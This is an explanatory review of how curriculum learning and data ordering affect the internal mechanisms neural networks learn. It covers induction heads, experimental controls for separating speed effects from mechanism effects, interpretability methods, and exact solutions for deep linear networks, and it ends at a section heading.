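# How curriculum and data ordering change which mechanisms neural networks learn

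## What it means for data order to change what a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples in small groups and adjusts the weights slightly after each group. Whoever runs the training chooses which examples come first, how the mixture changes along the way, and how much each example counts. *Curriculum learning* means making these choices deliberately, classically by going from easy examples to hard ones. Most studies of curricula have measured the final score. Newer studies examine the trained network's *mechanism*, the internal computation that produces its answers, to find out whether a different data order leads to a different computation or changes how quickly the network learns the same one.

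### Training one step at a time

The *loss* measures how wrong a network's predictions are on some set of examples. For a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), the loss is high when the model gave the true next token a low probability. The gradient of the loss is the direction, in the space of all the weights, in which the loss climbs fastest, so gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $B_1$ and $B_2$ for the first two batches of examples, and $h$ for the step size. Dherin, Avelin and colleagues (2025), in *How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning*, write out where two steps lead:

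$$\theta - h\nabla L_{B_1}(\theta) - h\nabla L_{B_2}\big(\theta - h\nabla L_{B_1}(\theta)\big)$$

The order of the batches matters because of the nested bracket at the end, where the second gradient is computed at the weights the first batch produced, not at the starting weights. Swapping the batches therefore gives a different sum.

A network with a single weight is enough to see it. Let the weight start at 0 with a step size of 0.1. Batch A has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0, and batch B has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. With A first, the weight stays at 0 and then B moves it to 0.1. With B first, the weight goes to 0.1 and then A pulls it back to 0.09. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, gives the general rule for small steps:

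$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} = \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B) + O(\eta^3)$$

Here $\eta$ is again the step size, $g$ is a batch's gradient, and $H$ is its Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes with the weights. In the one-weight case, the formula gives exactly the 0.01 found by hand. Sweeney used the formula to predict which of two orders would leave a language model with the lower loss on a third dataset. For instruction data, the prediction was right 98.1% of the time after one step on each source and 73.1% after twenty.

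A difference of this size need not last. If training keeps alternating A and B in the toy example, the weight settles close to 0.5 whichever batch came first, because the combined loss has a single valley. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) makes the standard point that order does not affect the final solution when the loss has one valley, but the loss of a neural network has many, and the order of updates can affect which one a run descends into.

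Several of those valleys may fit the training data equally well. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, trained networks to judge whether a string of parentheses balances, a task on which several different algorithms reach perfect training accuracy. For example, one rule could check only that there are as many closing parentheses as opening ones, while another could also check that each closing parenthesis has an earlier opening one to match. If both rules give the same answer on every training string, they get the same training score, and which one the network learns depends on something else, such as the initial weights, the architecture or the order of the data.

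Researchers follow a training run by saving copies of the weights at intervals, called *checkpoints* or snapshots. The loss often does not fall smoothly from one checkpoint to the next. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer network on sequences of the form "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for images, the digits are labels drawn afresh for each sequence, and the correct continuation is 0. With five possible labels, random guessing scores 20%. Accuracy first stayed on a *plateau* at about 50%, because the network had learned only to choose one of the two labels in the sequence. Then the loss dropped abruptly and accuracy reached 99.99%. Singh and colleagues attribute the sudden drop to three subcircuits that each develop smoothly but lower the loss only when they work together, so a network can be learning a mechanism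 while its loss stays flat.

### Heads, layers and circuits

Nearly all the experiments in this literature use *transformers*, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in its input, and each layer adds something to those vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running sum as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Layers contain attention heads and feed-forward layers. An *attention head* moves information between token positions. At each position it computes a query, compares it with a key at that position and every earlier one, and brings over information mostly from the positions whose keys match the query. A *feed-forward layer* transforms each token's vector separately. A *circuit* is a set of these parts that together carry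 out one identifiable computation.

The best-understood circuit is built around the *induction head*, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the input. Given the sequence A B C D A, it predicts B, because B followed the earlier A. The circuit uses two attention heads in different layers.

1. A *previous-token head* in an early layer copies information one place forward. After it has run, the vector at position 2 holds both "this token is B" and "the token before it was A".
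2. The *induction head*, in a later layer, acts at position 5. Its query comes from the current token, A, and its keys come from the records of preceding tokens that the first head wrote. The match is at position 2.
3. The induction head copies the token it finds there, B, towards the output, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

The second head depends on the first head's output, and Elhage and colleagues accordingly found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, where it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's probability. Random tokens make a good test because the rule holds for any A and B, and memorizing common word pairs would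 not help. In every language model they examined with more than one layer, Olsson and colleagues saw these heads form early and abruptly in training, at a visible bump in the loss curve. A later section covers which kinds of text make them form earlier.

Different parts of a network can implement the same circuit in this sense. In Singh and colleagues' network, several second-layer heads became induction heads. Deleting the strongest one left accuracy at about 98%, and so did deleting all the others. Two training runs may therefore use different heads for the same matching and copying, which should count as one mechanism.

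### Answers from the context and answers from the weights

An induction head uses information in the input. This is an example of *in-context learning*, in which the network learns from its input sequence without changing its weights. (Olsson and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any improvement in prediction as the context gets longer.) *In-weights learning* is slower. Repeated updates store an association in the weights, and the network uses that stored association to answer.

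Reading a label from the context and recalling it from the weights give the same answer on most inputs, so it is hard to know which one a network is doing. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) used sequences that separate them. A transformer saw eight pairs of handwritten characters and labels, then one more character whose label it had to predict. Each type of character kept the same label throughout training. Suppose a certain character always had the label 17. At test time, the context pairs that character with 0 and another with 1, then ends with the first character again. A network that reads the label from the context answers 0, and a network that relies on its weights answers 17. The reverse test leaves the queried character out of the context, so only the weights can supply the answer, and a random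 guess is right about once in 1,600 tries.

The related distinction between *memorizing* and *generalizing* solutions concerns how a network handles new examples. A memorizing solution gets the training examples right by storing them, or features peculiar to them, while a generalizing solution applies a rule that also works on new examples. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026), each sequence shows four short strings, each followed by an answer. Within a sequence, the answer is either always the string's first token or always its last. The network must infer the rule from these four examples and apply it to a fifth string. When trained on a fixed set of 20,000 sequences, a network can lower its training loss without learning to do this reliably, and only testing on new sequences reveals the failure.

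A language model has to store some facts in its weights, because it has no other way to know a capital city that its prompt does not mention. Memorizing becomes a problem when a network stores individual cases instead of learning an available rule. Memorizing and learning a rule can also rely on different parts of the network. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on sequences from a limited set of Markov chains (random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one). Some networks memorized the chains and others generalized to new ones, depending on how many chains the training set held, and they traced these behaviors to different subcircuits.

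### Ways of changing the data

The mildest intervention is to reorder a fixed set, so that every run sees the same examples the same number of times but in a different sequence. LeDoux tried this on arithmetic modulo 9,973, with a training set that covered 0.3% of the possible inputs. Two fixed orderings reached 99.5% accuracy on unseen inputs within 659 passes through the data, while ordinary shuffling reached 0.30% after 5,000 passes. Because the gap is so large and the source is a preprint by a single independent researcher, it would be unwise to rely on the result before someone else replicates it.

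*Staging* changes the mixture of training data from one phase of training to the next. Bruijns and colleagues started with nine copy-the-last-token sequences for every copy-the-first-token sequence and moved steadily to equal shares by the end. Staging usually changes the total share of each kind of data as well as the order. On this schedule, about 70% of all sequences were copy-last, against 50% in the comparison runs, so a careful experiment needs a way to separate the effect of the totals from the effect of the order.

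*Reweighting* keeps the examples in the same order but changes how much some of them, or some tokens within them, count in the loss. A token with a weight of zero is masked, which means the network still reads it as input but is not corrected for predicting it badly.

The founding definition of a curriculum covers staging and reweighting at once. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, start from the target distribution $P(z)$ over examples $z$ and train on a sequence of altered versions of it,

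$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z),$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1 and the weight $W_\lambda(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. No example's weight may fall as training goes on, the variety of the data (its entropy) must rise, and at the end every weight is 1, so the last phase uses the target data unaltered. Nothing in the formula mentions difficulty. Bruijns and colleagues' schedule satisfies it, although neither copying task is obviously the easier one.

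### From scores to mechanisms

Bengio and colleagues (2009) traced the idea of a curriculum to animal training and to Jeffrey Elman's 1993 work on teaching a small network a simple grammar. In one of their experiments, a network learned to classify rectangles, ellipses and triangles, and it did best when it spent the first half of the available training time on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. They offered two explanations: a curriculum speeds up training, and it guides training toward better minima of the loss. They could judge both only by test error. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers with easy-first, hard-first and random orderings and found almost no benefit under standard conditions, though easy-first training helped when the training budget was very short or the labels were noisy. Since then, researchers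 have learned to identify circuits inside transformers, and some now choose training data to shape a particular circuit. *Patterning* starts from a desired internal structure and derives the data that should produce it. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) describes three-billion-parameter language models whose training begins with data meant to form a particular circuit. In its main comparison, the model trained this way needed 82 billion tokens to pass the validation performance that the ordinary model reached at 100 billion, and it stayed ahead until the comparison ended there. The ordinary model might have caught up with more training.

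### Three possible outcomes

That last doubt comes up repeatedly in this literature, so it helps to have fixed names for the effects a data intervention may have had.

A *speed effect* changes when a mechanism forms, but sufficiently long runs end up alike. Wang and Murfet made a small language model's induction circuit form earlier or later by reweighting its training data. If the delayed model eventually forms the same circuit, the reweighting affected only the timing.

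A *change in odds* means that the same solutions remain possible but a different share of runs reaches each. Runs vary by chance because a random number, the *seed*, sets the initial weights, the shuffling of the data, or both. Bruijns and colleagues trained networks from 100 seeds on each of their two schedules. All 100 runs with the staged mixture found a solution that worked on new sequences, compared with only 22 of those with constant equal shares. Equal shares made the generalizing solution rarer but did not rule it out.

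A *mechanism effect* means that the runs end with different internal computations. To look for one, Bruijns and colleagues excluded the seeds that had failed to generalize and compared the remaining networks from both schedules, which answered new sequences about equally well. They replaced the output of the second layer's attention heads with its average value, which removes whatever those heads contribute to a particular answer. In the networks trained on the constant mixture, accuracy fell to 51.9% on copy-first and 42.9% on copy-last. In the networks trained on the staged mixture, it fell to 2.06% on copy-first but stayed at 99.1% on copy-last. The constant-mixture networks ran both tasks through the same heads, while the staged-mixture networks had a separate route for copy-last. To count as a mechanism effect in the full sense, the difference must also survive further training on the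 same final data, since two networks that differ at one checkpoint may be at different points along the same path. The next section covers experiments that can settle this.

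## How experiments separate a change of speed from a change of mechanism

Comparing two networks at one fixed training step cannot show whether the order of the data changed what they learn or only how soon they learn it. In a hypothetical case, a circuit needed to pass a test forms at step 5,000 with data order A and at step 9,000 with order B. A researcher who stopped both runs at step 7,000 would find the circuit only in the order A network and might conclude that data order changed the mechanism, while one who stopped them at step 10,000 would find it in both.

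| Both runs stop at | Order A | Order B | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 steps | no circuit | no circuit | order has no effect |
| 6,000 steps | circuit | no circuit | the orders produce different mechanisms |
| 20,000 steps | circuit | circuit | order has no effect |

No row gives the right answer, which is that order B delays the circuit by 4,000 steps. To find the delay, the researcher has to save checkpoints throughout both runs and record when the circuit appears in each. Inspecting the networks only at step 6,000 would not reveal it, because the network trained with order B does not have the circuit yet.

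The result at 6,000 steps would look the same if order B never produced the circuit, so the runs have to continue well past the last transition. A flat loss curve is not enough to show that this point has passed, since the parts of the induction circuit in Singh and colleagues' network developed while the loss stayed on a plateau. One sensible approach is to find the slowest run that forms the circuit and train every run for several times as long. Even then, a run with no circuit at step 20,000 might form it later or never. Frequent checkpoints also help, because some mechanisms, including induction heads, can fade later in training, and a late checkpoint alone could miss them.

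In real runs, the better order can change during training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on algebra and then combinatorics problems, and another copy in the opposite order. They scored checkpoints every 13 steps of the second stage by the sum of their accuracies on the two subjects. One order led by 0.112, and soon afterwards the other led by 0.116. This reversal appeared in all three seeds. Researchers who stopped at step 30 would have recommended the opposite order from those who stopped at step 55.

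### Keeping everything except the order the same

Changing the order of the data usually changes something else as well. Four confounds come up most often:

- **Filtering:** if training stops before a curriculum reaches its hardest or noisiest examples, the network never sees them, and the benefit of leaving out bad data looks like the benefit of a good order.
- **Domain mixture:** sorting text by difficulty may also move news, code and fiction to different points in training, so a change in subject matter passes for a change in difficulty.
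- **Recency:** networks tend to do best on what they saw last, so an order that ends on data resembling the test scores well whatever came before.
- **Training-set size:** a curriculum that starts with a small pool of examples and adds to it repeats the early examples more often, and the repetition may produce a gain that the researcher credits to their being easy.

The basic control is to give both arms of the experiment the same examples and the same number of tokens. Matching training steps or documents is not enough if the curriculum puts short documents first, because a run stopped partway will have trained on fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues had 962 algebra problems and 622 calculus problems, so reversing the order of the subjects also changed the length of the final stage. When they cut every stage to 622 problems, the ranking of the orders in their analysis reversed. Doubling the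 amount of data in their experiments raised accuracy by 0.046, while the effect of order averaged about 0.02.

A shuffled arm, which uses the same examples in random order, provides the baseline and can also separate the effect of filtering from that of ordering. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) sorted ten billion tokens of web text from easy to hard and found that some models did best before the end of training. These models might have gained only from missing the hardest text, so the researchers shuffled the data each model had seen up to its best checkpoint and trained again. Models trained on the shuffled subset did better than the ordinary random baseline but worse than models trained on the same subset in easy-to-hard order. Filtering therefore explains part of the gain in benchmark scores, and order seems to explain the rest.

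Training in the reverse order tests whether the direction of a curriculum matters. *QuRating* (2024) trained models on 30 billion tokens sorted by how much expertise a text requires. Going from low to high expertise raised average performance on in-context learning tasks by 0.6% over random order, and going from high to low raised it by 0.5%. Putting simple text before difficult text cannot explain a gain that appears in both directions, although only the low-to-high order improved predictions on held-out text. In contrast, *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) found that reversing one of its curricula removed much of that curriculum's advantage in accuracy.

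### Giving both runs the same ending

Both arms should finish with a long phase of identical data in the same random order. This removes the difference in recency and is also the main test of whether data order changed the mechanism. If the difference between the arms disappears during this phase, the order changed only the timing of learning or had a temporary effect.

Forgetting is the most common temporary effect of data order. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy summed over two subjects was 0.048 higher when the subjects were mixed throughout training than when they were taught one after the other. About 76% of the gap came from the subject taught first, which the networks had partly forgotten by the end of training. Adding a final phase of training on both subjects would show whether the loss lasts.

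The final phase works as a test only if the weights can still change. Many training schedules shrink the step size, or *learning rate*, towards zero, so a difference between two networks could survive this phase because neither had much opportunity to change. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a small language model, gives some evidence that this matters. Its team found that raising the share of carefully selected data during the last 10% of training gave the best result under a schedule that held the learning rate constant and then dropped it. The same change slightly worsened the score under a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout. The team suspects that the cosine schedule's rate was by then too low for the model to adapt, but they have not yet tested this.

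The recency effect also depends on the learning-rate schedule. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that models trained at a constant rate strongly overfitted to the last part of their data, while models whose rate fell steadily to zero did best on batches from slightly before the end. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports a test in which each model received the same high-quality data in a different tenth of its training run. The data worked best in the position where a model trained on uniformly mixed data had the lowest loss when re-evaluated on its past batches after training. Depending on the schedule, that position could be well before the end. An experiment that compares data orders therefore needs the same schedule in both arms. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes variants that help separate the effects of order and schedule. One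 shuffles the data and lowers the rate, another orders the data and lowers the rate in the same way, and a further one orders the data and then continues at a constant rate.

Optimizers, the programs that turn gradients into weight updates, can also retain information from earlier steps. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, give the half-life of such an average as $\log(0.5)/\log\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of the old average kept at each step. At the common settings of 0.9 and 0.999, the half-lives are about 7 and 693 steps. A final phase of several thousand steps is longer than both, but one of 300 steps is shorter than the second. Researchers should also say whether they reset these averages between phases.

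### How many seeds are enough

Suppose that 12 of 20 runs form a circuit under order A and only 5 of 20 do so under order B. A success rate of 60% against 25% looks like a clear change in odds. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if order makes no difference. There are 17 successes among the 40 runs, and the chance that exactly $k$ of them fall in arm A is

$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{20}{17-k}}{\binom{40}{17}}.$$

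The probabilities for $k=12$ and above sum to about 0.027. The equally uneven splits in favor of order B add the same amount, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.054, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. One more success under order A would lower it to 0.025. If the same percentages held with 40 runs per arm (24 against 10), the p-value would be about 0.003.

With three seeds per arm, a yes-or-no outcome like this can never reach the significance threshold, because even the most extreme result, 3 of 3 against 0 of 3, gives a p-value of 0.1. Showing that a data order rules out a solution is harder still, because a solution that appears in 10% of runs has about a 12% chance of appearing in none of 20 runs. The change in odds that Bruijns and colleagues found is convincing partly because they ran so many seeds.

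Differences in average scores can also be unreliable. Chen and colleagues compared six pairs of subjects in both orders, using three seeds per arm. The largest effect of order was −0.062, which exceeded in size the 0.054 they had calculated the design could reliably detect. When they repeated the whole three-seed experiment twice, they got +0.010 and −0.015. Ordinary variation between seeds accounted for only about a quarter of the variance across these repeats. Luck probably also contributed to the original result, because they had chosen the largest of six effects.

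Many studies cannot detect this. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) reports that random order matched a curriculum's best score at most steps. That conclusion rests on one random ordering because the researchers did not have time to run the other two planned seeds.

### When Do Curricula Work?

The best-known test of curricula, from 2020, used several of these controls. Earlier results had been encouraging. For example, Hacohen and Weinshall (2019) repeated each condition 50 times in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* and found that nearly every version of easy-first training they tried improved an image classifier's accuracy.

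Wu and colleagues scored each image by how often networks trained without it classified it correctly. They defined 180 schedules for enlarging the pool of training images and ran each one in three orders: easy images first, hard images first, and random. The random order was the control because its pool grew at the same pace as the other two. Any benefit it shared with them therefore came from the changing size of the training set, not from ordering by difficulty.

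The experiment tested 540 strategies on each dataset, training each strategy with three seeds for 35,200 steps, equal to 100 ordinary passes through the data. Many strategies beat the average ordinary run. But if noise is normally distributed, the best of 180 equally good settings will land about 2.7 standard deviations above their average by chance. To allow for this, Wu and colleagues trained 540 ordinary networks, divided them into 180 groups of three and used the group with the best average as their baseline. No curriculum beat it by a statistically significant margin. On one of the two main datasets, the best average came from the random order.

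Ordinary networks of similar design learned the images in much the same sequence, but showing hard images first made a network learn those images earlier. Final accuracy was about the same anyway, so the order had little effect on the result, as far as test scores can show.

Easy-first training did help in two settings. The first was a very short budget of 1,760 or 352 steps (352 steps is about one pass through the data). At 352 steps the random arm also beat ordinary training, so the growing pool explains some of the gain. The second was noisy data, which Wu and colleagues created by scrambling between 20% and 80% of the labels. Easy-first training won by a wide margin at every noise level, but the best schedules at 20% and 60% noise filtered out the mislabeled images for the whole run. They saw the same overall pattern on a larger collection of food photographs.

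Later work has mostly confirmed the short-budget result, but its other findings are mixed. *Development and Comparison of Scoring Functions in Curriculum Learning* (Kesgin and Amasyali, 2022) found significant gains on images when another, already trained network supplied the difficulty scores, but the choice of score made no significant difference on text. In Zhang and colleagues' language models, five of six difficulty measures gave easy-first training an early lead, up to about four billion tokens, which then narrowed as training approached ten billion. Elgaar and Amiri likewise found that models went through the same sequence of phases and that curricula mainly changed how long they spent in each.

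One result from Zhang and colleagues is harder to explain as a difference in learning speed. They trained some models on a curriculum and others in random order, then trained all of them on the same ten billion new tokens in random order. Models that had finished the whole curriculum, and so had seen the same data as the baseline, ended up 2.6% ahead on average benchmark accuracy. The lead reached 3.5% for models that left the curriculum early, at their best checkpoint, but these had skipped its hardest text. The learning rate stayed constant, so the weights were free to change during the second phase. This is decent evidence that some effects of order last for at least ten billion tokens. It does not show that the models had different mechanisms, because the researchers measured only benchmark scores, and they repeated their main settings only twice.

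Fine-tuning results are inconsistent about which order works better. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reordered a fixed set of 20,000 mathematics problems for three language models. Putting the problems with the most reasoning steps first raised one model's accuracy on a set of school-level word problems from 62.5% to 70.9%, while putting those with the fewest first lowered it to 60.4%. On a harder test, another model did worse than the shuffled baseline with either order. Each test had only 512 problems, so a single score has a sampling error of about two percentage points, and many of the smaller differences could be noise.

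### Measuring the mechanism

All of these comparisons rely on scores. Researchers need other measurements to tell whether two networks compute their answers differently, and each measurement can mislead in a different way.

An *out-of-distribution test* uses inputs on which rival mechanisms give different answers. In the parentheses task, the string ")(" is such an input, because the counting rule accepts it and the matching rule rejects it. These tests take little compute and can cover many seeds. However, they can only distinguish rules the researcher thought of, and a network may fail on unfamiliar inputs for unrelated reasons.

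The scoring can also hide the difference. Chen and colleagues ran 40 training runs on data in which each half gave the same answers in a different form, such as ¾ and 0.75, to see which form the model would adopt. Their scoring program treated the two forms as equal on all 250 test items, so the experiment could not detect a preference. Before running an experiment, they now check that a model trained on only one form scores at least twice as high on that form as on the other.

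*Ablation* removes part of a network and measures how much worse the answers get. Bruijns and colleagues used it on their second-layer heads. A large drop in performance is direct evidence that the network needs the part, but it can be misleading if the removal gives later layers a kind of input that never occurred in training. A small drop is weaker evidence that the network doesn't need the part, because other parts may compensate, as they did when Singh and colleagues deleted their strongest induction head.

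*Activation patching* tests where in a network a particular piece of information matters. In the earlier task, for example, the correct answer to the prompt "A 0 B 1 A" is 0.

1. Run the network on this clean prompt and save the vectors it computes at each layer.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "A 1 B 0 A", for which the right answer is 1.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer replace the vectors at the changed positions with the saved ones.
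4. See how far the answer moves from 1 back towards 0.

If patching moves the answer back, the information that decides it was present at those positions in that layer. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, or the positions will not line up, so *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) limits its patching to corruptions that keep the length unchanged, such as replaced words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of corruption and success measure could change the conclusions, and recommends replacing tokens with other plausible tokens. A comparison between two data orders therefore needs the same prompts, corruptions and success measure for both.

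*Direct logit attribution* divides up the network's final prediction. A transformer scores each possible next token $t$ by comparing the final vector with a readout vector $u_t$ for that token. Since the final vector is a running sum, the score (the *logit*) divides into one contribution from each part $c$ of the network:

$$\text{logit}(t)=u_t\cdot\sum_c o_c=\sum_c u_t\cdot o_c$$

Here $o_c$ is what part $c$ added to the vector. Real networks rescale the vector just before this step, so researchers hold the scale fixed when they compute the sum. The method takes only one run of the network, but it misses indirect effects. For example, a previous-token head may contribute almost nothing directly to the final score, even though the induction head cannot work without it.

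A *prefix-matching score* measures the attention pattern that Olsson and colleagues use to identify induction heads. Researchers feed the network, say, 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and average a head's attention to the matching positions during the second half. The score is easy to calculate at every checkpoint, so it is useful for timing when the pattern appears. But a head can attend to the right token without copying it, and the score does not show whether the network relies on the head when processing ordinary text.

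An internal difference between two networks is not enough to show that they use different mechanisms. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned in six stages. The researchers averaged the model's activations on test prompts about each stage's material, and the six averages lay along a straight line in training order. Training on the same stages in reverse would presumably reverse the order of the averages along the line. Data order would have caused that difference, but it would not show that the two models compute their answers differently. To show that, researchers have to find that changing or removing the part that differs affects the two models' answers in different ways.

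## Exact theories: teacher–student and deep linear networks

For a few very simple networks, researchers can write equations for the whole course of training. They can then calculate how any data schedule, including one never tried in an experiment, would affect the speed of learning and the final weights.

In a *teacher–student* model, a fixed network (the teacher) labels randomly generated inputs, and a second network (the student) learns to match those labels. Researchers choose the teacher's weights, so they know the correct solution exactly. With thousands of input dimensions, chance fluctuations nearly cancel out, and the student's error depends on a few summary numbers, such as how closely its weights line up with the teacher's. Researchers can then describe training with a few equations for these numbers instead of tracking every weight.

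A *deep linear network* multiplies its input by two or more weight matrices in sequence, with no nonlinear step between them. A single matrix could compute the same function, but training the deep network is more complicated because the size of each layer's update depends on the current weights of the other layers.

### The equation for one mode

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training dynamics of a linear network with two weight matrices and squared error. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. Everything the network can learn from the data is then contained in the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into *modes*. Each mode pairs one pattern of inputs with one pattern of outputs, and its size $s$ measures how strongly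 the two go together. In data about living things, for example, the mode that separates plants from animals would be large because it predicts many features, while the mode that separates two similar birds would be small.

If the initial weights line up with the modes, the network learns each mode independently. Let $p$ be the weight that carries a mode into the hidden layer and $q$ the weight that carries it out. The network's strength on that mode is $a = pq$, and its error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-pq)^2$. Gradient descent with small steps gives

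$$\tau\frac{dp}{dt}=q\,(s-pq),\qquad \tau\frac{dq}{dt}=p\,(s-pq),$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each weight's speed is proportional to the other weight, so when both are near zero, neither moves much. The product rule gives $\tau\,da/dt=(p^2+q^2)(s-a)$. If the two weights start out equal, $p^2+q^2$ is $2a$, and the equation becomes

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a\,(s-a).$$

Growth is slow at first because $a$ is small, and slow at the end because $s-a$ is small. Starting from a strength $a_0$, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

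$$a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0}.$$

Setting $a=s/2$ gives the time to half strength:

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-a_0}{a_0}.$$

If a strong mode with $s=2$ and a weak one with $s=0.5$ both start at $a_0=0.01$, the strong mode reaches half strength at $\tfrac{\tau}{4}\ln 199\approx 1.3\tau$ and the weak mode at $\tau\ln 49\approx 3.9\tau$. The network therefore learns the two modes one after the other, although both are in the training data from the start.

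Saxe and colleagues checked the formula against simulations with small random initial weights, which are not aligned with the modes. The curves matched reasonably well, and so did those of a network with a nonlinear hidden layer trained on the same task. They warn that the match with the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

### What staging does to a mode

Suppose a researcher strengthens the weak mode early in training, for example by using data in which its input and output patterns are more strongly correlated. The table shows the formula's results for two such schedules. "Half strength" means half of a mode's final value, so it is 1 for the strong mode and 0.25 for the weak one.

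| Training data | Strong mode at half strength | Weak mode at half strength | Final strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data throughout | 1.3τ | 3.9τ | 2 and 0.5 |
| Weak mode raised to $s=2$ until time τ | 1.3τ | 0.8τ | 2 and 0.5 |
| The two sizes swapped until time τ | 2.1τ | 0.8τ | 2 and 0.5 |

The swap reverses the order in which the network learns the modes but does not change their final strengths. Once both runs train on the final data, the difference between them fades quickly. At time $4\tau$, the weak mode has a strength of 0.496 in the run that raised it and 0.264 in the ordinary run. By $10\tau$, the values are 0.500 and 0.499. If the raised phase continues until $2\tau$, the mode overshoots to 1.87, but training on the final data then brings it back towards 0.5.

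The endpoint stays the same because there is only one solution for the final data. The loss of this kind of linear network has saddle points, where progress can stall, but its only local minimum is the best solution. The endpoint also stays the same if the hidden layer is too narrow to hold every mode, because the network keeps the strongest modes of the data it is training on.

In the one-mode case, the internal weights also end up the same under any schedule. Multiplying the first of the two equations by $p$ and the second by $q$ gives equal right-hand sides, so $p^2-q^2$ stays constant during training, whatever values $s$ takes. The final data determine $pq$ and the initial weights determine $p^2-q^2$. Together these fix how the product is divided between the two layers, so the schedule affects only the speed of learning.

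### When the endpoint depends on the path

The argument fails if the final data do not determine a unique solution. For example, a network might predict a number from two cues, $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with both weights starting at zero. In the final data the cues always appear together, so $x_1=x_2=1$, and the correct answer is 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these data perfectly.

- A run that sees only the final data ends at $(0.5,\,0.5)$.
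- A run that first trains on cue 1 alone, with the same correct answer, enters the final phase at $(1,\,0)$.
- A run that first trains on cue 2 alone enters the final phase at $(0,\,1)$.

The last two runs already fit the final data, so their gradient is zero and further training doesn't change them. Given cue 1 alone, the three networks output 0.5, 1 and 0. This is a mechanism effect because the networks rely on different inputs. It disappears if the final data also include some examples of cue 1 alone, because $(1,\,0)$ is then the only solution.

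Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, give the general rule for a linear network that trains on one task after another until each has converged:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W_{\text{old}}\,(I-UU^{\top})+BA^{+}.$$

The columns of $U$ span the directions in which the new task's inputs vary. The first term keeps the old weights in every other direction, and the second is the new task's solution. In the two-cue example, the final inputs vary only along the direction in which both cues rise together, so any difference between $w_1$ and $w_2$ created in the first phase remains.

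Stopping early, or shrinking the learning rate to zero too soon, can also make the endpoints differ. At time $2\tau$ in the earlier example, the weak mode has strength 0.47 in the run that raised it and 0.07 in the ordinary run.

The initial weights matter as well. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved two-layer linear networks whose layers start with different sizes. They describe the imbalance with a number $\lambda$, which in the one-mode case is $q^2-p^2$. Repeating the earlier derivation without assuming equal weights gives

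$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=\sqrt{\lambda^2+4a^2}\;(s-a).$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is the equation from before. With a large $\lambda$, the square root is nearly constant and the mode approaches $s$ at about the same rate whatever its size. At $\lambda=10$, both the strong and the weak mode reach half strength after about $0.07\tau$, so there is almost no delay for a curriculum to remove. The larger layer's weights hardly change, and the network learns much like a single-layer one. Researchers call this the *lazy* regime, and the regime in which internal representations change substantially the *rich* regime. Because training conserves $\lambda$, no choice of data can change it in this model. Dominé and colleagues found that the regime depends on the architecture and the overall scale of the initial weights as well as on $\lambda$.

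Weights from earlier training can hinder a student for longer when it is nonlinear. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) studies a student that learns from one teacher and then switches to another. The student is large enough to learn both and has no trouble learning the second from random initial weights, but it can do worse when it starts from the weights it learned from the first. Similarity between the teachers helped the student soon after the switch but hurt it in the long run.

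### A theory of easy and hard examples

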